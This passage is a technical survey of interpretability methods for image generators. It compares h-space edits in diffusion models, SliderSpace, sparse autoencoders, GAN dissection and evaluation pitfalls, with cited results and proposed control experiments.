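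To find an edit for smiling, they train a small network to produce an offset Δh that they add to the activations. The training uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and sentences into comparable lists of numbers, to adjust Δh until the change in the picture matches the difference between "face" and "smiling face". Training takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. The search isn't unsupervised, because someone has to name the edit first.

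In their examples, the offsets had the properties that make directions useful in GANs. The same offset had the same effect on different pictures. Doubling it strengthened the edit, reversing it produced the opposite, and adding two offsets combined their effects. An offset averaged over 20 pictures worked almost as well as the original, even when it was also averaged over the steps.

Eighty people compared the h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. They preferred the h-space edits overall in 94.9% of comparisons for ordinary changes to faces, 76.8% for churches and 63.1% for changes unlike anything in the training faces, such as turning a person into a Pixar character. The study didn't include a GAN.

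Photographs are easier to edit this way than with a GAN, because a diffusion model that adds no random noise during generation can be run backwards to recover a photograph's starting noise almost exactly. But the edits have a narrower range. Kwon and colleagues report that they mostly affect the main object and seldom change the overall style or the objects around it. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), however, uses h-space to control artistic style in a diffusion model that works on compressed pictures.

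### Searching h-space without labels

Text prompts find only the edits somebody thought of, like the attribute labels in InterFaceGAN. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, therefore applied PCA to h-space:

1. Generate many faces and save the activations at every step.
2. Compute the principal components separately for each step.
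3. Join the first components from all the steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on.
4. Add a multiple of a direction to the activations while generating a new face.

Several directions had clear effects, including ones for pose, gender, age and smiling. Random directions of the same length barely changed the face, and longer ones damaged it. This comparison is a weak test, as it was in the GANSpace experiment on cats, because a random direction captures little of the variance.

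Haas and colleagues added the offset to both P_t and D_t. The edits still worked, perhaps because the small changes add up over many steps, but they were weaker than with the method of Kwon and colleagues. The special formula therefore makes edits stronger but isn't essential, and leaving it out means running the network once per step instead of twice.

The principal components, except the one for smiling, changed the whole face. To find smaller edits, Haas and colleagues looked for the directions in the activations that most change the noise estimate at one step. They used the Jacobian J of the estimate with respect to the activations. For a 256 × 256 image with three colour channels, J has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or more than six billion entries, so the program never stores it. The program starts with random vectors and repeatedly multiplies them by JᵀJ, using derivatives of the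 network, while keeping them perpendicular to each other. The vectors gradually turn towards the directions that change the estimate most.

This gave directions that open and close the eyes or mouth and raise the eyebrows. Each direction came from a single face but had a similar effect on other faces in the examples. A user can also mark a region to find the directions that change it most. ReSeFa does something similar for GANs but, unlike this method, also penalises changes outside the region.

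A search that finds k directions at each of T steps gives kT candidates for a person to look through. The objection to GANSpace, that some directions will look meaningful if there are enough candidates, applies here too. Haas and colleagues found the principal components harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, where the training photographs are less alike than aligned faces.

They measured entanglement only for directions computed from labelled examples. They edited faces, scored the results with CLIP, and then repeated the test after subtracting the overlap with the other directions, as in InterFaceGAN:

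| Direction | Intended change | Largest side effect | Intended change after subtraction | Largest side effect after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

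Before the subtraction, three of the five directions changed another attribute more than the intended one. The subtraction helped in every case, as it had in Progressive GAN's Z but not in StyleGAN's W. But it didn't fully separate the attributes, and the glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

H-space also differs from W in that it doesn't determine the whole picture. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two faces and kept the noise the same, features such as gender moved from one picture to the other, but the backgrounds stayed. Shortcuts in the U-Net carry some information about the picture around its narrowest point, which is the layer being edited.

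Other papers apply more of the GAN methods to diffusion models. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) follows Voynov and Babenko in using a second network that has to recognise each shift. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) uses the Jacobian of the first half of the U-Net to find directions for the noisy picture itself. It reports that different pictures share many of these directions and that most change one attribute. It also reports that the noisy pictures lie on a curved surface, much as Choi and colleagues found for codes in W. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) uses the local geometry of h-space to choose its edits.

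### SliderSpace: components of the output

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, avoid the question of which layer to search. They look for the main differences between the finished pictures, then train a small change to the model for each one. The user supplies a prompt such as "picture of a monster", and the method does the rest:

1. Generate about 5,000 pictures from the prompt with different starting noise, and save the model's guess at the finished picture at each step.
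2. Convert every guess into a list of numbers φ with CLIP.
3. Compute the principal components v₁, v₂, … of these lists.
4. For each component, train a small change to the model's weights, called a slider, that moves φ in the direction of vᵢ.

Each slider has the form ΔW = BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. At rank one, changing a layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The rule edits that Bau and colleagues made to GANs were also low-rank. Training minimises

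1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ),

where Δφᵢ is the change that the slider causes in the CLIP numbers. If vᵢ is (1, 0) and the slider moves φ by (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. If the slider moves φ by (3, 0), the loss is 0. Finding 64 sliders takes less than two hours on one graphics card.

GANSpace applies PCA to the generator's own activations, whereas SliderSpace applies it to CLIP embeddings of the generated images. SliderSpace's sliders are new weights that reproduce the variation found in those embeddings. They therefore show what the model can generate from a prompt, but not where or how it stores the differences. They also miss any variation that the CLIP embeddings don't capture.

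The main tests used SDXL-DMD, a fast diffusion model that needs only four steps. Gandikota and colleagues switched on three random sliders out of 32 for each picture and found that the pictures varied more than without sliders, while matching the prompt about equally well. People then compared grids of pictures. The table shows how often they chose the grid made with sliders:

| Compared with | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
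|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD alone | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| SDXL-DMD with a language model's help | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| SDXL, the slower original model | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |

Fast models of this kind often lose variety, which makes SDXL-DMD alone an easy opponent. The lead over SDXL is smaller but still clear.

Another test compared pictures from two sets of 64 sliders with the pictures SDXL draws for 4,388 named artists. Measured by FID, the range of pictures from sliders for "artwork in the style of a famous artist" was closer to the named-artist pictures than the range from sliders trained on hand-picked styles. Both tests measure the variety of a whole set of pictures, not whether a single slider changes one attribute and leaves the others alone.

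Gandikota and colleagues write that PCA guarantees each slider a distinct meaning because the components are perpendicular. But perpendicular directions can still share an effect, as the age and glasses directions in StyleGAN's W did. Training also pushes each slider towards its component, but the slider may not match it exactly.

### Sparse autoencoders

PCA can't find more directions than there are channels, and all of them have to be perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder has neither limit. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as

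x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ is the strength of that feature. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses only a few features at a time.

Suppose a layer has two channels and the generator represents trees as (1, 0), doors as (0, 1) and windows as (0.7, 0.7). PCA can return only two directions, so at least one of the three objects gets no direction of its own. A sparse autoencoder can learn a direction for each. It favors representing the activations (0.7, 0.7) as one window rather than as 0.7 of a tree plus 0.7 of a door, because one window uses fewer features.

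Researchers developed this use of sparse autoencoders mainly for language models, where single units often respond to several unrelated things. *One-Step is Enough* applies them to SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can make a picture in one or a few steps. Using so few steps avoids much of the problem that activations differ from step to step.

GAN dissection left open whether single units are the best building blocks. Sparse autoencoders allow each building block, or feature, to combine any number of units. But they are trained only to find features that reconstruct the activations. As with dissected units, researchers still have to find out what each feature responds to, then change it to see whether it affects the picture.

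### Naming the directions

Unsupervised methods find directions without naming them. To name them, Gandikota and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe the difference between paired pictures with and without a slider. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) argue in *SCALEX* that unsupervised searches of h-space are impractical on a large scale because every direction has to be interpreted by hand. They wanted to study social biases in Stable Diffusion, which requires comparing hundreds of concepts.

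Zeng and colleagues start from the name instead. They run the model on a prompt such as "a doctor" and record the activations in h-space, so the prompt is the label. In an ordinary diffusion model, these activations are noisy and change from step to step. The researchers therefore add a small set of weights that lets the model produce a nearly finished picture in one pass, and they keep only the activations from that pass.

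To measure a bias, they compare the neutral prompt h₀ with a female version h_f and a male version h_m:

Δ = d(h_f, h₀) − d(h_m, h₀),

where d is the cosine distance. If "a female doctor" is 0.30 from "a doctor" and "a male doctor" is 0.10 from it, Δ is 0.20, so the model's default doctor is closer to the male one. Chefs, construction workers and police officers came out closer to male, and teachers were more balanced. Replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" gave very similar results, with a correlation of 0.92. The professions that leaned most towards male in h-space were also the ones for which the model drew the fewest women, so the distances do reflect what appears in the pictures.

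Comparing prompts solves the naming problem but limits the search, because it can only reveal associations that somebody thought to write down. This was also the original objection to labels. Zeng and colleagues partly get around this limit by grouping the activations for a large collection of captions and looking for unexpected groups.

### Are diffusion models harder to interpret?

Li and colleagues, who tested GANSpace's components as sliders, write that the latent spaces of diffusion models are generally less interpretable than those of GANs. They reason that a GAN makes a picture directly from a structured vector, while a diffusion model gradually removes noise and has no clearly defined axes for attributes such as age. This claim comes from their review of earlier work, and their own experiment used only StyleGAN2. Gandikota and colleagues also write that diffusion models lack the natural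 disentanglement of GANs. Kwon and colleagues, however, describe a diffusion model's h-space as having the same useful properties as a GAN's latent space.

Much of the disagreement is about which numbers count as the latent space. The starting noise is the closest equivalent of z, but it is hard to use. When Haas and colleagues looked for a smile direction by averaging labelled examples, they needed only a few in h-space but more than 200 to get a similar result in the noise. So the view of Li and colleagues fits the noise well but h-space less well. Even in h-space, the directions work best on aligned faces and control only part of the image. None of these studies compared a GAN and a diffusion model on the same attributes with the same test, so we can't say how large the difference is.

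Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators*, argue that diffusion models and similar designs are hard to interpret because the process that turns noise into a picture is nonlinear, and they learn a linear version of it. They worked with a flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model that moves noise towards a picture along a learned path. A second network converts the picture at any point on the path into 1,024 numbers, and training makes these numbers change according to one fixed matrix L:

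g_t = e^{tL} g₀.

(The full version adds two entries to keep track of time.) g₀ and L then determine the whole path. The natural directions of L, called modes, are candidates for edits.

To test the modes, Turan and colleagues changed one at a time in many faces and used CLIP to check whether each face moved towards a description. The score is 1 if every face does and 0 if half do. The best mode scored 0.97 for glasses, 0.94 for brown hair, 0.52 for smiling and 0.45 for looking young. In a version trained to match only the start and end of the path, the best scores were 0.48 for glasses, 0.50 for brown hair, 0.50 for smiling and 0.32 for looking young.

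The results for glasses and brown hair are strong, but the one for smiling is hardly better than in the weaker version. Each figure comes from the best of about a thousand modes, and the test doesn't measure side effects, such as the brown-hair mode darkening the whole picture. The faces were only 32 × 32 pixels, and training the model to follow the whole path made its pictures slightly worse, with an FID of 10.1 instead of 7.5.

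In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) chose a diffusion model over a GAN because they wanted clearer controls. They study what language models that accept images associate with words such as "trustworthy". Their program shows a model two pictures that differ along one slider, has it pick the one that fits the word better, and repeats this with the other sliders. The answers are useful only if people can tell what each slider does.

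Earlier studies of this kind with human participants used StyleGAN and GANSpace. Cherep and colleagues switched to SliderSpace on a diffusion model called FLUX because many GANSpace directions remain entangled and FLUX's pictures are more realistic and varied. They did not test the two methods against each other. They trained 64 sliders for each of four subjects and kept by hand the ten with recognisable and useful effects. A small set also kept the cost down, so some of the other 54 may have been usable. GANSpace's best-known edits were also picked by hand, so the switch doesn't show that an average SliderSpace direction is less entangled than an average GANSpace one.

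## What the methods share, where they differ and how to test them

Every method for finding units or directions produces a list of candidate edits, and a person then decides which ones are useful. The table compares how the methods produce these candidates and includes InterFaceGAN, which needs labels, as a reference.

| Method | What it searches | What it maximises | Labels and human choices | Computing cost | Evidence |
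|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | Z or W | separation between two labelled groups of faces | classifier labels before the search | 500,000 faces to generate and score | intervention, scored by classifiers |
| GAN dissection | units of one layer | overlap with an object, then the effect of forcing units off and on | a segmentation network's classes before the search | thousands of pictures to segment, plus a search for each class | correlation, then intervention |
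| Learned directions | Z | a second network's accuracy in recognising each shift | people set the number of directions before and judge them afterwards | about 10 hours for BigGAN | intervention, scored by the second network and by people |
| GANSpace | W, or activations in BigGAN | variance | people pick components and layers afterwards | 2 minutes for StyleGAN, 1.5 hours for BigGAN | intervention, mostly judged from selected examples |
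| SeFa | weights of the layers that take in z or w | change in those layers' output | people group the layers before and name directions afterwards | under a second | intervention, scored by classifiers and people |
| StyleSpace | style channels | overlap with a region, or consistency across examples | a segmentation network or 10 to 30 examples before; people check channels afterwards | about 10 seconds for one region | gradients or correlation, then intervention |
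| Local geometry | the code of one picture | change caused by a small step | people judge the edits afterwards | 0.05 to 12 seconds per picture | intervention, scored by image distance and people |

For SeFa, choosing the layers and looking through the candidates takes far longer than the computation.

GANSpace, SeFa and the local methods all compute the eigenvectors of a matrix. GANSpace uses the covariance of the activations, SeFa uses AᵀA and the local methods use JᵀJ. They measure different kinds of change, but all return perpendicular directions ranked by the size of that change. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* uses Voynov and Babenko's method instead, on the grounds that interpretable directions don't have to be perpendicular.

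### Are units better than other axes?

Dissection and StyleSpace look at single channels, while the other methods look for combinations. Starting from single channels makes sense if they match recognisable concepts better than other axes through the same space do. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested this on AlexNet, an image classifier. Other axes should match fewer concepts if training aligns concepts with the units, and about as many if concepts lie along most directions in a layer.

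The test had four steps:

1. Take the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and call their activations f(x).
2. Draw a random rotation Q and replace f(x) with Qf(x). Each new axis is a weighted mix of all 256 units.
3. For each axis, mark the 0.5% of positions where it is most active, and compare them with labelled objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts in photographs. Count a match if the IoU is above 0.04.
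4. Count how many different concepts have at least one matching axis.

The rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation loses no information, because applying Qᵀ before the next layer gives exactly the same outputs as the original network. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in matched concepts in two more versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects.

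The weights in a random rotation explain the size of the drop. With 256 units, a typical weight is about 1/√256, or 1/16, so a unit that responds to lamps contributes only about a sixteenth of its value to each new axis, which also combines the values of 255 other units.

This is strong evidence that the units in AlexNet are better than random mixtures, but it doesn't show that they are better than well-chosen ones. In a GAN, an edit based on one well-chosen mixture removed watermarks more cleanly than ablating whole units did.

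There are reasons to expect units to be special in generators too. Progressive GAN divides negative values by five separately for each unit, and each of StyleGAN2's style numbers scales one channel. The network does neither of these things to a rotated axis. But this is only an argument from the design, and a direct test would have to cover causes as well as matches:

1. Rotate the activations r at every grid position with the same Q, and apply Qᵀ before the next layer so that the pictures stay the same.
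2. Dissect the new axes with the same object classes and a new threshold for each axis. Check both ends of each axis, since a rotated axis has no natural "off" side.
3. For each class, choose the 20 best axes and the 20 best units on one set of pictures, and remove them on another. Removing an axis q of length one means replacing r with r − q(qᵀr). If q is a single unit, this sets the unit to zero.
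4. Compare how much of the object disappears and how much the rest of the picture changes.

Random rotations alone would be a weak baseline. Twenty random axes out of 512 capture on average only 20/512, or 4%, of the squared length of any given direction, so removing them would probably leave most trees in the generated images. The test should therefore also include principal components and axes trained to match the same objects.

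### Neurons in language models

Researchers studying language models have recently returned to the same question. Many of them had abandoned single units, which they call neurons, for sparse autoencoders.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The figures depend on which activations are ignored as too weak and on what counts as one job.

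Cammarata's work on image models is closer to GANs. The last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had almost no neurons that people could interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, single neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car. If generators behave similarly, the number of units that dissection can label may depend on details of the architecture. That would fit the differences in dissection results between three versions of Progressive GAN.

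Other studies measured what neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model to zero on each run. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

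*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. This resembles the tree units in GANs, where a recognisable unit is usually one of many that contribute to the same object.

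*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, tested 23 language models against the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each piece of text rose about twentyfold, so a full explanation of one output gets longer as the model grows.

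The findings from language models make it more plausible that units are a good starting point in generators. They can't replace a rotation test on a generator, because language models process text and most of their neurons are structured differently from convolutional channels.

### Can a search without labels find the true factors?

A generator's units or directions may be easy to interpret without being the factors that vary in the world. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone aren't enough to tell whether they are.

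Suppose that a generator has two independent latent numbers, each from a standard bell-shaped distribution. The first, z₁, sets the angle of a face, and the second, z₂, sets the length of its hair. Now define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. Like z₁ and z₂, a and b are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A second generator could take a and b as its input, calculate z₁ = (a − b)/√2 and z₂ = (a + b)/√2, and produce the same face. The two generators produce the same distribution of faces, but in the second, changing a alters both the angle and the hair.

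The theorem makes this general. Let z have at least two entries, with a density that is a product of separate densities, p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

Every entry of f(z) therefore depends on every entry of z. If a method that uses only the pictures finds a code that is perfectly disentangled for one generator, that code is completely entangled for the other, and the method cannot determine which generator made the pictures.

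The result does not depend on the entries being normally distributed. If each entry is uniform between 0 and 1, we can transform it to a normal distribution, rotate the vector, and transform the results back. The distribution is still uniform, but each new entry combines all the original ones.

Methods that search a trained GAN can also use its weights and activations. SeFa, for example, finds the same edits in both generators despite the rotation. If the second generator takes Qz as its input, its first-layer weights are AQᵀ, and SeFa's matrix becomes QAᵀAQᵀ. When n is an eigenvector of AᵀA, Qn is an eigenvector of the new matrix, and moving along Qn in the second generator makes the same edit as moving along n in the first.

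That still doesn't mean its edits are the angle of the face and the length of the hair. If both attributes change the first layer equally strongly and at right angles, the eigenvalues are equal, and SeFa has no reason to prefer z₁ and z₂ to a and b. To choose between them, a method needs an extra assumption about what meaningful edits look like. Each assumption has known exceptions:

| Method | Assumption about meaningful edits | Exception |
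|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | they have different variances and lie at right angles | a sportier car also moves to an open road |
| SeFa | they strongly change the layer that takes in the code | glasses in Progressive GAN |
| Learned directions | they are easy to tell apart | mixed, random edits to anime faces are easy to tell apart too |
| StyleSpace | one channel controls one attribute | age |
| Hessian penalty | they don't affect one another | a ball that changes both colour and position |

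Locatello and colleagues also tested how much such assumptions help in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress a picture into a short code and rebuild it. They used six methods meant to encourage disentanglement, on seven collections of pictures with known factors, and ran each method at six strengths with 50 random starting points.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify good runs without labels. Settings chosen using one dataset and one metric matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time when applied to a different dataset and metric.

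We can't assume these percentages hold for GANs, but the starting point may affect GAN results too. Most tests of GANSpace, SeFa and StyleSpace use one published generator for each image dataset. Training the same design again might change how cleanly the best directions separate attributes. Repeating a search on several generators of the same design, each trained from a different starting point, would show how much of a method's success is due to luck.

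### Reading the layout of a picture

Some of what a generator encodes may not show up in any single unit or direction. Xu and Zheng recovered the layout of objects from a weighted sum of all the units' activations. They trained the weights on 51,200 generated images, using labels from a segmentation network, and tested them on another 10,000.

The linear read-out was sometimes inaccurate even when it performed nearly as well as more complex ones. For Progressive GAN bedrooms, its average IoU was 33.2%, compared with 34.3% for the best nonlinear version, and both disagreed with the labels on a large part of the picture.

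The read-out also needs surprisingly few labelled pictures. On StyleGAN2 faces, training it on a single picture gave 69.8% of the IoU it reached with the full training set. With 16 pictures, the figure was 88.1% for faces, 78.3% for bedrooms and 73.5% for churches. Each picture labels a very large number of pixels, but they all come from one scene. The generator must therefore represent hair or walls in much the same way from one picture to the next.

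In another test, Xu and Zheng classified pixels without training any weights. They averaged the activations of each class's pixels across 3,000 faces, then assigned every pixel to the class whose average was closest in direction. The examples show reasonable outlines, with errors near the edges.

The read-out also lets a user draw a layout and get a matching picture. A program adjusts z until the read-out matches the drawing. For faces and bedrooms, a read-out trained on eight pictures gave results that matched the drawings better than those guided by a full segmentation network (39.4% against 34.3% for faces and 21.7% against 17.3% for bedrooms). It did worse for churches (19.6% against 23.1%). It also did poorly with hats and glasses, which Xu and Zheng attribute to how rarely these appear in the training photographs.

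### Turning a bedroom into a depth map

A generator also has to account for the shape of a scene. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) looked for an offset that makes StyleGAN generate a depth map of a bedroom, where each pixel's brightness represents the distance to the nearest surface, instead of a picture of the bedroom.

A search of W+ found a fixed offset d that brings G(w + d) as close as possible to the depth map a separate network estimates from G(w). The search used about 2,000 generated scenes, though 200 were often enough, and took less than two minutes. The generator's weights didn't change, and the same offset worked for other scenes. Other offsets produced maps of surface direction, albedo (paint colour without lighting), shading (lighting alone), and single object classes such as beds and lamps.

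The table compares StyleGAN's maps with those of networks built for the task:

| Map | Measure | StyleGAN | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | error, lower is better | 0.102 | 0.124 to 0.139 |
| Surface direction | error, lower is better | 0.083 | 0.050 to 0.051 |
| Outlines of five kinds of object | average IoU, higher is better | 82.0% | 87.7% |

Generated bedrooms have no true depth to compare with, so Bhattad and colleagues treated one network's depth estimates as correct. They had already fitted StyleGAN's depth offset to that network's estimates, without fitting the competing networks to them. StyleGAN's lower error is therefore weak evidence that its depth maps are better, although the maps clearly follow the shape of the room.

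The albedo and shading maps provide a more independent check, because multiplying them should reproduce the original picture. Bhattad and colleagues searched for each map's offset separately. In their examples, the product of the resulting maps was still closer to the original picture than the product of the maps from the network that had guided the search.

They also tested whether a search like this could make StyleGAN produce anything at all, by looking for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of the picture. They found none, which suggests that the search can't produce just anything. But a swap is an especially hard test because it moves everything across the picture. A closer control would be to search for a meaningless map that keeps everything in place, such as one that assigns an arbitrary brightness to each colour.

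The offsets don't yet work reliably on real photographs, because inversion gives codes that don't respond to them in the same way.

### What the generator uses

Xu and Zheng's read-out leaves open whether the later layers use the same weighted sum when they draw the picture.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction for other networks, between what a network encodes, which trained read-outs detect, and what it uses, which they don't. Xu and Zheng's editing method doesn't show whether the generator uses what the read-out detects, because the read-out only helps choose a new z, from which the generator draws the picture as usual. One could test the read-out itself by moving the activations in one region along the "hair" direction and checking whether hair appears there.

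Bhattad and colleagues change the generator's input, and its own layers then produce the depth map. This shows that StyleGAN can produce a depth map when its code is pushed in the right direction, but not that it computes depth when generating an ordinary bedroom. To test that, one would need to change the encoded depth of a single chair and see whether its size, its shading and which objects it hides change to match.

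In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and two vectors that each worked for one task but produced an unrelated third one when added together. So a search that can adjust a vector freely may find one that has the desired effect without matching any concept the network normally uses. This concern applies more to Bhattad's offsets, which were fitted to a target by a search, than to SeFa's directions, which are computed directly from the weights.

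Ablation can understate how much a group of units matters. If several groups can each produce a window, removing one may change very little even though the generator normally uses that group.

### How evaluation can mislead

A method often scores well on the quantity it was built to improve, as Voynov and Babenko's did on recognition accuracy. Most of the methods that Locatello and colleagues tested were meant to make the entries of the code uncorrelated, and they did so for the randomly sampled codes used in training. But researchers usually work with the average code for each picture, and the entries of those averages generally became more correlated as the pressure to remove correlation increased.

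*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of that study, reports that different measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled. A comparison of GAN methods should therefore report more than one measure, including at least one that none of the methods optimises.

Attribute classifiers cause a different problem, because they can learn the same correlations as the generator. Suppose a classifier has seen mostly older people with glasses and computes

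age score = wrinkles + 0.5 × glasses.

An edit that adds only glasses raises the age score by 0.5 and so looks entangled, while one that also smooths wrinkles enough to lower the score by 0.5 leaves it unchanged and looks clean. The classifier would therefore rank the two edits in the wrong order. Training it on photographs in which glasses are equally common at every age would reduce the error. Testing on synthetic pictures with known factors avoids the classifier's bias, but such pictures are much simpler than photographs of faces.

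Selection is the hardest problem to see from a published paper. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance. The paper repeats the mistake on purpose with a randomly weighted language model and finds principal components that correlate with whether a film review is positive.

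The same arithmetic applies to a face generator. If we compare 512 components with an unrelated attribute and accept a 5% risk of a false match each time, we should expect about 26 false matches. Picking edits by eye carries a similar risk, but we don't know the error rate.

Controls can show how much of a result comes from the method. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) includes a good one, in which ablating 20 random units instead of the artifact units left the FID almost unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a trained network with a randomly weighted one, a partly trained one, or a randomly rotated copy of a layer. Random weights are too easy a comparison for most GAN methods, because a generator that produces only noise has no smiles or trees to find. A partly trained generator would be a stricter test.

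GANSpace and SeFa still lack a control that uses random directions limited to the same layers. Raters should judge these mixed in with each method's own directions, without knowing which are which. The researchers would fix edit strength in advance, based on how much the edits change the picture, and publish scores for every direction, including those that did nothing recognisable.
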